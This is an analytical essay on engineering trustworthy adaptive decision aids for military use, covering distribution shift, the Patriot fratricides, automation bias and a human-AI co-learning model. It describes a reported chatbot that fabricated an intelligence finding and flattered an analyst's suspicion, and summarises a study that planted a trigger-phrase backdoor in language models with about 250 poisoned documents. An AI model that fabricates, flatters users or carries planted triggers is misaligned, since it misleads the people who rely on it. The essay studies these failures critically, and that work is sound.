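# Systems engineering for explainable and trustworthy adaptive decision support in military operations

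## Adaptive decision support and the engineering process it must pass through

A decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that gives an operator assessments, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to the operator. Armed forces use such aids to sort sensor data, judge threats, plan operations and propose courses of action. The usual aim is to reduce cognitive load, the mental work a task demands of a person at a given moment, because more sensors and faster weapons give officers more to absorb in less time. Many newer aids contain components that learned their behaviour from data, and engineers disagree about what would justify relying on them. Much of that disagreement falls within systems engineering, which covers a whole system from stated needs through design, integration and testing to operation and retirement. Engineers developed its methods for machines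 whose behaviour they could specify in advance.

In a hypothetical example, an officer on air-defence watch aboard a warship has forty tracks from radar and data links. A track is the running record of one detected object's position, speed, height and probable identity. Most of the tracks are airliners, but track 31 is flying low, does not answer radio calls and is 40 kilometres away, closing at 280 metres per second. It could reach the ship in about 140 seconds. The decision aid ranks track 31 as the top threat, shows which weapons could reach it, and proposes one more radio challenge and then firing a missile. The officer can accept, change or ignore this proposal. Waiting could lose the ship if the track is an enemy missile, but firing would kill the crew if it is a friendly jet with a dead radio.

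The job is realistic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe nearly the same task in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In their example, an aid for a tactical air defender reports airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units available to intercept them.

### Rules, training and three meanings of "adaptive"

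Two different kinds of software could produce that threat list. In a rule-based aid, programmers work with experienced officers to write what the officers know as rules. One rule might raise the priority of any track that gives no identification, flies below 100 metres and closes faster than 250 metres per second. Navies and armies have relied on such aids for decades. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s contained expert systems, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, and could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on.

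Planning staffs got similar help, at least in prototype. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), written by the developers of CADET, reports that the tool expanded a commander's sketch of 2 to 20 high-level tasks into a battle plan of up to 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. An officer then edited the plan. Deep Green, a later programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to read a commander's hand-drawn sketches, generate options for every side and predict the likelihood of many futures. *Beyond Chess* (USC Information Sciences Institute, 2008), an account from one of the participants, describes the programme's design and hopes but gives no results.

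To build a learned aid, developers instead collect thousands of past tracks, label each with what it turned out to be, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its scores fit the labels. Nobody writes the 250-metre threshold, and the model may not contain one. *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Johnson, 2021), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how such a system learns from data sets meant to represent operational conditions and then produces predictions from new data in operation. Training can pick up combinations of speed, height and route that no expert thought to mention, but an engineer who wants to know why track 31 came first has no rule to read.

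Whether the model keeps changing after training matters as much. A developer can deliver a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed, or one that keeps adjusting itself at sea, for example from each ranking that an officer accepts or overrides. With the second kind, two ships that received identical copies would have different decision aids six months later.

People in the field use "adaptive" for at least three kinds of change, which makes this distinction easy to miss. Sometimes they mean that the model learns during use, as with the two ships.

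Sometimes the model stays the same and the division of work between officer and machine changes. An earlier paper, Johnson's *A Systems Approach to Battle Management Aids*, describes three modes. In manual mode, the officer gathers and weighs the information in her head. In semi-automated mode, the machine fuses the data and displays options with estimates of their consequences, and she chooses. In fully automated mode, the machine decides while she monitors it and overrides it when necessary, so the software no longer meets the definition of a decision aid. Johnson wants future systems to have a supervising layer that monitors the situation and selects the mode to suit it. Full automation is meant for operations too fast for human reaction, but it also requires very high confidence about what the tracks are. These criteria can conflict, because a raid that leaves no time to think is also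 likely to produce many doubtful tracks.

An aid can also adapt in a more ordinary way, through updates from its developer. The model in service stays frozen until a new frozen version, retrained or repaired elsewhere, replaces it. The main fielded example in the United States has changed this way.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to intelligence work, at first mainly to drone video. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as a government-owned platform developed by Palantir. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts.

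*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the most useful public description of Maven's parts. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that shaped much of the system. She leaves out operational detail because the system is in use. In the version she describes, Maven pulls in sensor data, runs computer-vision algorithms that highlight images for analysts to review, and carries a proposed strike from the analyst through the chain of command to the unit that will fire. It also shows friendly forces and targets on a map and stores damage assessments after a strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that once a person approves a strike, Maven sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units through the Army's existing fire-control software.

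Only some of this relies on learned models. The computer vision algorithms that search video and radar images for vehicles or ships are trained on labelled pictures. The Pentagon has since added large language models, which are also learned, to work through text in a system that now processes about 6 million pages a day, according to the officials Terrill cites. Routing approval requests, drawing the map, filing damage reports and formatting orders are jobs for conventional software. Users see all of it on one screen. Because of this mixture, a mistaken detection that somebody approves will reach the guns as a correctly formatted order.

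Maven has meanwhile spread far beyond the unit that tested it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users above 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Another official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which took place between those two counts. A March memo from the deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make Maven a programme of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, having already moved its situation reports from a manual process to a Maven application. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among the newer uses.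 *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. These reports are good evidence that the services want Maven and that senior officials have ordered its adoption, but they don't show how often its learned parts are right.

### The V-model, and where learning breaks it

Systems engineers often draw the development of a system as a letter V. Down the left arm they specify, from the users' needs to the smallest component. At the bottom they build. Up the right arm they test, from the smallest component back to the users, and each test checks the specification at the same height on the other arm. For the threat-ranking aid it might look like this:

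| Left arm: what engineers specify | In the invented aid | Right arm: the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Users' needs | Officers spot real attacks sooner and do not fire on friendly aircraft | Crews work with the aid in realistic exercises |
| System requirements | Every inbound missile enters the top three within two seconds of detection | Testers check the whole aid against each requirement |
| Subsystems and their connections | The track feed, the ranking and the weapons list exchange data in an agreed format | Engineers join the parts and test them together |
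| Components | The ranking function returns a score for every valid track | Programmers test the function alone |

The top row on the right is validation, checking that the system meets its users' needs. The rows below it are verification, checking that the system and its parts meet their specifications. An aid can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a ranking that meets its two-second requirement every time may still give the officer too many false alarms. Pairing the two sides also lets engineers plan each test while they write the specification it will check, and shows them which level on the left to reopen when something fails on the right.

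The scheme assumes that engineers can state the requirements fully. A rule-based program closely matches its requirements, but developers usually train a component because they cannot write the rule, such as exactly what makes a track threatening. The training examples therefore become part of the specification, and no reviewer can read a hundred thousand tracks the way she reads a page of requirements. Developers can still require a level of performance, such as placing 99 missiles out of 100 in the top three, but the number means little unless they also specify which missiles, in what weather, and among how much civilian traffic. The requirement needs a statement of operating conditions, which is the range of situations in which developers have shown that the system works and in which crews may use it.

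Maven's developers partly avoided this problem. Probasco reports that Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work at the 18th Airborne Corps, set goals for the contractors instead of hard requirements, and that his commander judged progress by how efficient targeting became rather than by development milestones. This left the team free to change direction, which Probasco considers one reason the project succeeded. But a goal of faster targeting doesn't specify how many wrong detections are too many, and testers need that number to decide whether a system fails.

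The engineering process also assumes that outputs are repeatable. Johnson contrasts traditional systems, which may be highly complicated yet give a predictable output for a given input and conditions, with AI systems that are "complex and nondeterministic". "Nondeterministic" is too strong for a frozen ranking model, which will normally return the same score for the same track data unless its designers built in some randomness, as they often do with language models. However, testers can't safely infer from one case how the model will handle a similar one. If it ranks track 31 correctly at 280 metres per second, they can't be sure that it does so at 285, whereas they can check both cases by reading the written rule. A model that learns in use loses repeatability as well. It can rank the same track first on Monday and fourth on Friday, by which time Monday's test report describes an earlier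 version of the model.

The V also ends once the system has been validated and handed to its users, but Johnson argues that validation may have to continue during operations. The argument is clearest for a model that keeps learning, but it also applies to a frozen one, because operating conditions change. Engineers call a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. Soldiers working with Maven encountered one when the weather changed and an algorithm's performance dropped. They told Probasco's team that the algorithm still worked but that they could see it should do better, so they went to the developers, who improved it across different weather conditions. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to coincide with military exercises, so they in effect repeated the right arm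 of the V several times a year.

The weather example is encouraging about the cycle but also a little worrying, because the users who caught the fault happened to know what good performance looked like. A fault that appears only in rare situations might last through several cycles before anyone notices it. Each repair also produces a new model, and the old test results are only partial evidence of how that model will perform.

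### Johnson's four challenges

Bonnie Johnson worked in industry on automated decision aids for naval combat systems and missile defence before she joined the Naval Postgraduate School. Her 2021 paper briefly explains why defence engineers find this hard. It describes the problems and the research under way at the school but reports no trial of an aid with operators, so its value lies in its account of the problems.

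Johnson compares six uses of AI (loan approval, advertising, medical treatment, shipping routes, self-driving cars and military tactical decisions) on ten factors, including uncertainty, time available, the presence of adversaries and the margin for error. She rates tactical decisions as extreme on all ten. The ratings are her own judgement, and she seems to understate the difficulty of medical decisions. She treats diagnosis as relatively straightforward, with plenty of training data and often enough time for another opinion, which may not be true in emergency medicine. Still, the comparison is a useful warning against assuming that findings from a hospital will apply on a ship, where the officer has 140 seconds and may face an enemy who is trying to deceive her.

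Data are also scarce. Military records may be classified, hard to validate or open to tampering. Some data exist but are never saved, and some have to come from simulation, fleet exercises or war games. This would be a serious problem for the invented watch. Real missile attacks on warships are rare, so the developers would train the model largely on staged ones, and it would learn the assumptions of the people who staged them.

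The challenge Johnson calls "a new frontier for systems engineering" includes both the trouble with the V-model and the way these systems fail. On failure, she draws on an initiative by the international professional body for systems engineers, which warned of unanticipated failure modes that may occur suddenly and have root causes that are difficult to trace.

The last of the four challenges is adversaries. Rival states are building their own decision aids, and attackers can corrupt the data a model trains on or receives in operation. Threats also keep changing, so a model trained on last year's missiles may face a new one. In response, researchers at the school are working on systems that "continue to adapt and learn during operations". This creates a conflict between two of the challenges, because learning during operations helps against an enemy who changes his methods but is also the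 property that most undermines the V-model. It would also give the enemy a way to influence what the model learns, through the data he chooses to expose it to. Johnson lists the two challenges without ranking them, but an engineer with a delivery date has to decide which takes priority.

Johnson writes that systems that adapt and learn produce unforeseen outputs and behaviours, and that "the intent of some AI systems is to do just that": to team with a human decision-maker, take over some of the cognitive load and produce intelligent recommendations. The reasoning seems to be that an officer most needs help in situations the designers did not anticipate, where an aid that returned only answers they had already worked out would not help her. On this reasoning, a useful aid must sometimes recommend something that no engineer specified, and an engineering process that treats every unspecified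 output as a defect would reject useful aids along with dangerous ones.

That seems partly right, but it conflates being unexpected with being hard to check. CADET also produced plans of hundreds of actions that nobody had specified, but it was built from knowledge that people had written down. Kott and colleagues insisted that it stay within the commander's concept and within doctrinal rules that the user could understand, so an officer surprised by a plan could still check it against doctrine. A surprising recommendation from a learned ranking may have no readable rule behind it, and a brilliant recommendation and a blunder look the same on the screen. The practical problem is how the officer with 140 seconds, or a test team with a year, can tell whether a surprising recommendation is good.

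### The rival answers

Nearly everyone who works on the problem wants calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand, but they disagree about how to achieve it. An officer who fires on the basis of the system's list when her own radar picture contradicts it shows automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. An officer who has learned to ignore the list may fail to respond when it identifies a real missile.

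Some engineers favour explainability, the degree to which a user can learn why the system gave a particular output. They hope an officer who sees a bad reason will reject the ranking based on it. Others would base trust on tested and bounded behaviour. They would use a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and a runtime monitor, a separate component that warns, limits the system or hands over control when the system leaves set bounds. A third group wants to design operator and machine together as one system, beginning with authority allocation, the decision about which of them proposes, approves, acts or can veto. Some of its members have extended the V-model to cover trust. Advocates of early fielding expect to learn things from real use that they could not learn on a test range, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accordingly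 recommend putting new aids into command centres during real operations. Others would limit an aid to narrow uses, or keep it out of service, until its developers have provided enough evidence.

These positions overlap, and a programme can pursue each in part, but they compete for the same money and time. How to divide those resources depends a good deal on whether explanations lead operators to better decisions, whether a person reviewing recommendations at operational speed catches the wrong ones, and whether evidence about one version of a model still holds for its replacement.

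## How a learning decision aid comes to behave in ways nobody planned

The officer at the console has little information to explain a surprising recommendation, but an investigator with time and the logs can often find the cause. The cause may lie in the data, in the quantity that training optimised, in the connections between components, or in habits that operators form over months of use. Often the software has behaved as it was trained to, without any malfunction, in a situation where that behaviour is wrong.

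### Distribution shift and the Epic sepsis model

Suppose the developers of the warship's threat-ranking aid trained it on exercises in which attacking missiles flew low at 250 to 300 metres per second, and nearly every slow track was a helicopter or a light aircraft. Training adjusted the model's parameters to give slow tracks low scores, because that reduced its errors on these examples. An enemy then buys attack drones that fly at 50 metres per second. The radar detects one and the data link passes it on correctly, but the ranking function gives it a low score, so the officer sees it in 27th place, below a row of airliners. The aid gives no warning, because the function has returned a valid score for a valid track, which is all its component test required. Johnson calls learned systems "wholly dependent on their training data sets", and the officer cannot tell from the screen that those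 data have a gap.

A shift can also do harm when every object looks as it did in training and only the mix changes. Suppose the aid flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In an exercise with 10,000 tracks, of which 1,000 are hostile, it raises 950 correct flags and 180 false ones, so 84% of its flags are right. On an ordinary patrol with 20 hostile tracks in 10,000, it raises 19 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so only 9% are right, even though the model and its error rates are the same. An officer who trusted the flag in the exercise would be wrong to trust it on patrol, and one who learns on patrol to ignore it may still ignore it during an attack.

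Medicine has a well-measured case. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to American hospitals, includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. External validation means that people other than the developer test a model on patients other than the developer's own. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred. When a stay with sepsis and a stay without it were picked at random, the model gave the stay with sepsis the higher score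 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

The study measured the gap but did not isolate its cause. Epic had built the model from records of three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so differences in patients, record-keeping and the definition of sepsis could all have contributed. The effect of shift was easier to see during the pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in 24 US hospitals around the arrival of COVID-19 and found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, report that Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 because the new disease had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever still raised the score, but it had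 become much weaker evidence of sepsis.

Hospitals could count the alerts and compare them with diagnoses within weeks, but a navy whose enemy changes tactics may have no outcome data until a ship is hit.

### An objective that leaves something out

Training adjusts a model to improve a number, and the number rarely contains everything a commander cares about. In the warship's case, let *p* be the probability that a track is a missile, *M* the cost of failing to fire at a missile and *F* the cost of firing at something else. Firing has the lower expected cost when

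*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the developers set *M* at 20 and set *F* at 1 to account for a wasted interceptor. The aid proposes firing at any track with more than a 1-in-21 chance of being a missile, or about 5%. The commander also cares about the crew of a friendly jet with a dead radio. If she would set *F* at 5, her threshold is 5/25, or 20%. The aid would therefore propose firing at a track with a 10% chance of being a missile, when the commander would want another radio call first.

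The aid's estimate of 10% may be accurate even though its recommendation is bad. More training data would improve the estimate but not the recommendation. An officer who asks how reliable the aid is will probably be told how accurate the estimate is, which won't help find the fault in the recommendation.

The Epic model seems to have had a version of the same problem. Hospitals want warnings that give staff new information, but developers usually score a prediction on whether it comes true. Of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The other 660 had, in many cases presumably because a doctor had already noticed the sepsis. An antibiotic order predicts sepsis well because it means a doctor already suspects infection, which also makes it a poor input for an early warning. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled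 the model to rely less on these orders and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients first. A threat-ranking aid could develop the same flaw if it learned to raise a track's priority whenever another ship had just challenged it. It would score well in testing but mostly give the officer information the rest of the fleet already had.

### Fabricated and unstable text

Language models bring a different problem, because a reader cannot see how much of their prose rests on the documents supplied. At each step, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software picks one, often with some deliberate randomness. Training rewards text that resembles real writing and, later, answers that people or automated graders rate well. None of this guarantees that the model checks whether a sentence about a ship's cargo is true. If the manifest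 doesn't show what is in the containers, the model can still make up an answer that reads as smoothly as a correct one. Developers now often connect the model to a search tool, which helps, but the model still composes its answer in the same way.

The output may also change when the same question is slightly reworded or simply asked again. Suppose ten analysts each ask about a ship carrying machine parts, and each answer independently has a 5% chance of inventing a dangerous cargo. The chance that at least one analyst gets a false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Any false alarm goes to the operations centre, while the answers about machine parts go no further. An organisation that passes on whatever is most alarming will therefore see more fabrications than the error rate of its tools would suggest.

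A recent American case roughly follows this path. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN exclusive, that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning an operation against the ship.

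Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays CNN's account. The underlying information came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which went to military officials. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

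The second use of AI deserves more attention than it has had. A chatbot's answer is recognizable as one when it appears in a chat window. Once the same claim is in the standard format, an officer who receives it later can't see any reason to treat it differently from a report that a team spent a week checking. Even if the formatting worked perfectly, it removed the best clue that anything was wrong.

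All public evidence for this case comes from one news organisation, CNN, and its anonymous sources. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and the other accounts repeat CNN's report. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The ship's destination is also uncertain. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* has the supposed components going to Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where they were bound. No one has published the chatbot's answer. It may have invented a fact or drawn a bad inference from a real but ambiguous one, and those faults would need different fixes. The claim that such "hallucinations",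 the usual word for fabricated output, were not isolated in the intelligence community comes from one of CNN's sources, without a count.

The analyst's question may also have affected the answer. A February paper from Princeton, described by Defense One (2026), found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence and keeps them within the views they already hold. An analyst who suspects weapons parts and asks about them could get an answer that supports the suspicion more strongly than the evidence does. Whether that happened here is unknown.

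### Corrupted and deceptive data

The episode with the Chinese ship shows why an enemy might plant false information, although nothing published suggests that anyone did so in that case. Homeland Security News Wire argues that decision aids improve as they take in more data, which encourages armed forces to combine their own sensor and intelligence data with commercial and open sources. It says each added source gives an attacker another way in, and that AI makes materials for an attack, such as synthetic images and forged documents, cheap to produce.

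An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, which engineers call data poisoning, or feed deceptive data to a finished model in use. Defenders have to look for these attacks in different places. A forged shipping document causes an aid to make an error about one ship, and an analyst can fix the problem by finding the forgery. Poisoned training data change the model itself, so it will keep making errors on a whole class of cases even if every later document is genuine.

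A small number of planted documents can poison a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by nonsense. About 250 such documents were enough to make the models produce nonsense whenever the phrase appeared, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data. However, the planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, and the experiment didn't test how many documents it would take to make a model misread a cargo manifest in a way that is hard to notice.

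An enemy may be able to mislead an aid that learns in use without forging any data. Suppose the warship's aid has recorded 40 tracks with a certain height, speed and approach route, and 20 of them were attacks. It puts the chance of an attack at about 50%. The enemy then flies the same profile 160 times in peacetime and turns away each time. Every record is authentic and every "harmless" label is correct, but the aid now has 200 such tracks with 20 attacks, so its estimate falls to 10%, below the commander's threshold of 20%. The estimate is still that low when the enemy next flies the profile and attacks.

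A security team looking for altered files would find none. The same flights would also mislead a frozen model, but only if its developers used them in the next round of training. Johnson describes a planned Navy organisation that would index, validate and audit data sets for developers. These checks would help against hackers who tamper with records, but an auditor checking whether each record is true would pass all 160 flights.

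### Parts that work separately and fail together

Systems that do not learn can also behave in unexpected ways. In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system, whose software ran on written rules, shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence reconstructed the events in its 2004 accident summary. Patriot's computer classified objects using rules about how they flew. The rules for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover many types worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path fitted them. The battery sent an electronic query to the aircraft's identification equipment but got no answer, most likely because the equipment had lost power. Some of the battery's communications gear was still in transit, so its crew lacked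 the wider air picture that might have corrected the error. They saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to respond, and fired in keeping with their rules for self-defence. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that officers ordered the launchers to ready as a precaution. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough for it to fire.

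If any link in either chain had been missing, the aircraft would probably have returned safely. The missile rules were broad so that no missile would be missed, and they worked as intended. They depended on the identification query to distinguish friendly aircraft, and the query depended on equipment aboard someone else's aircraft. "Ready" was a safe state in one mode and an order to fire in the other. Only the identification failure was a breakdown in the ordinary sense. Each part could have passed a test at its own level of the V-model, because the hazard lay in the assumptions built into each part about the others.

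The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, added a broader explanation in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That may suit a heavy missile attack, but in the main phase of the war Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. A system that misidentified one flight in 10,000 would have done so about four times. The Board was describing a distribution shift, although Patriot used written rules rather than a trained model. Crews were using those rules in a different mix of traffic from the one engineers had written them for. Because the rules were written down, investigators could read the classification criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones, whereas a learned classifier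 would have given them only scores to examine.

Poor connections between systems are also a disputed explanation for an American strike on an elementary school in Iran that killed more than 150 people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the error to people missing an analyst's note that identified the building as a school, and to systems that did not exchange data. If so, a decision aid that drew only on the other databases could not have used the note. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blame people.

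The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because humans were responsible both for deciding which databases to connect and for checking the target. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined so much as a career field over two decades that he struggled to find people for the work in 2017. If he is right, the human check that should have caught a gap between systems had been weakening long before the software arrived.

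### When operator and aid adapt to each other

Operators also change without any engineer planning it. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. At first, its operators are wary, accepting all the right ones and catching half of the wrong ones. After some months of mostly good advice, they look less closely and catch only a tenth of the wrong ones.

| | At first | After trust has grown |
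|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations, all accepted | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 50 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy of the aid | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong labels, if acceptances become training data | 5.3% | 9.1% |

The acceptance rate has climbed from 95% to 99%, but the aid is exactly as accurate as before and 80% more errors now get past the operators. A programme office watching the acceptance rate might well report that the aid was improving. A real improvement could produce the same rate. If accuracy had risen to 98% while the operators still caught half the errors, they would accept 980 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones out of 1,000, which is also 99%. The acceptance rate depends on both how accurate the aid is and how carefully operators check it, and nobody can separate the two without finding out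 independently which recommendations were right.

If the model is frozen, the only damage is the 40 extra errors. The damage grows if the developers treat each acceptance as a label meaning "correct" and train the next version on it. Wrong labels then rise from 50 in 950 to 90 in 990. Errors tend to cluster, so many of those 90 may be the same mistake, such as fishing boats that the aid took for fast attack craft. The new model will learn that mistake from examples that an officer appears to have endorsed. If the developers also test the new version against operators' past decisions, a model that repeated its predecessor's recommendations would score 99%. At the extreme, operators accept every recommendation, 10% of the labels are wrong, and human review adds no information.

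A simple audit would expose this. Checking 100 accepted recommendations from each period against what the objects turned out to be would find about five errors in the early period and nine in the later one. With samples that small, the difference could easily be chance, so a careful auditor would want several hundred. Establishing what the objects were is harder, because when the aid recommends leaving a vessel alone, there may never be any record of what the vessel was.

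The example assumes that people check less as they come to trust a tool. This has some support beyond the older experiments on automation bias. Defense One reports that researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on them even when they know the answer is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The finding may not fully apply to targeting officers, who have training, rank and legal duties. GZERO Media (2026) cites reporting by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who says that Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also says that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If ten people working round the clock shared 5,000 targets equally, each target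 would get just under three minutes. Some of the decline in checking may therefore come from a lack of time rather than from trust.

### A model of co-learning

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands and Cools of the Belgian Royal Military Academy (2025) try to model this mutual adjustment mathematically. They use system dynamics, which represents a situation as stocks (quantities that build up or drain away) and flows (the rates at which they do so). Their model has six stocks. The starting values come from their worked example and appear to run on a scale from 0 to 1.

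| Stock | Start | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expertise, *H* | 0.50 | Feedback from the AI | Cognitive load |
| AI competence, *A* | 0.40 | Feedback from the human | Uncertainty in the environment |
| Shared awareness of the situation, *S* | 0.25 | Updates that align the two | Gaps in what each observes |
| Trust calibration, *T* | 0.40 | AI performance relative to the human's | Opaque or poorly justified advice |
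| AI authority, *U* | 0.20 | Trust and shared awareness | Uncertainty in the environment |
| Cognitive load, *C* | 0.30 | The rate of incoming tasks | Handing work to the AI |

Feedback loops link the stocks. Two are reinforcing, meaning that a change leads to more change in the same direction. In the first, better explanations from the AI speed up learning on both sides. In the second, an AI that outperforms expectations gains authority, which brings it more data and may improve it further. The second loop resembles the acceptance-rate example, except that the aid in that example gained trust without improving.

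Three balancing loops work in the opposite direction. One lowers the AI's authority when uncertainty about the mission grows. Another increases supervision as that authority rises, through more reviews and demands for explanation. The third is a safety loop that automatically cuts the AI's authority and slows the flow of tasks when a person's cognitive load passes a threshold, so that they don't approve bad decisions because they are overloaded.

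Cutting delegation in that safety loop stops the machine from running ahead of a person who can no longer follow it, but it also hands work back to someone who already has too much. The tasks then have to slow down to relieve that person. A planning cell can postpone a decision, but the officer with track 31 can't, because the enemy sets the pace of her tasks. Johnson's earlier design for battle management aids does nearly the opposite, switching to full automation when events move too fast for people to react. Neither proposal includes a trial showing which does less harm.

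The printed equations don't contain the safety loop. Authority changes at the rate *k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃σ, where *T* is trust, *S* is shared awareness and σ is uncertainty. The worked example sets the three weights at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. Cognitive load does not appear, and the paper gives no value for the threshold. With these weights and the starting values, the uncertainty loop also looks weak. When σ is 0.35, authority rises at 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18 per unit of time. Maathuis and Cools want authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but if σ jumped to 1, the rate would be 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 = 0.0175, so authority would still rise slowly until trust or shared awareness dropped.

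The last term in the equation for load is −θ₂(1 − *U*), where 1 − *U* is the share of work still done by hand. Maathuis and Cools describe this term as the relief that autonomy brings, but as printed, it makes the load rise as more work is delegated. The sign may be a mistake, and the code behind their simulation may differ from the printed equation. Anyone who wanted to build on the model would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

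One example is a simulated one-hour planning session for an invented cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. An officer and an AI judge proportionality, the legal weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage. Expertise, competence and trust grow together for the first 30 minutes. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight loop can taper the AI's authority, authority drops sharply, and the proportionality score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the hour, about 26 minutes, so the planners would have to delay, replan or abort. Part of this result comes from the model's assumption that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, which is odd because disabling an air-defence network is presumably worth the same to the pilots whoever planned it.

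No field data support any of this. Maathuis and Cools chose the model's starting values and weights for a hypothetical case and did not fit them to observations of real crews. They judge the model effective because it behaves as expected from doctrine, for example by withdrawing autonomy under uncertainty, but they designed it to do that. The model is more useful as a list of things to measure, such as whether trust really falls faster than supervisors can respond. They cite one experiment on co-learning, by van den Bosch and colleagues, in which people and robots worked on a simulated urban search and rescue task. Structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partners, but the teams did not necessarily perform better.

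## The case for making the system explain its recommendations

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide and saw the symbol for a missile. If their screen had also shown that this label rested on flight path alone, that the aircraft had sent no identification reply, and that the label might change if the aircraft turned, they would have had a reason to wait, though they might still have fired. People who put explanation first want decision aids to give operators such reasons.

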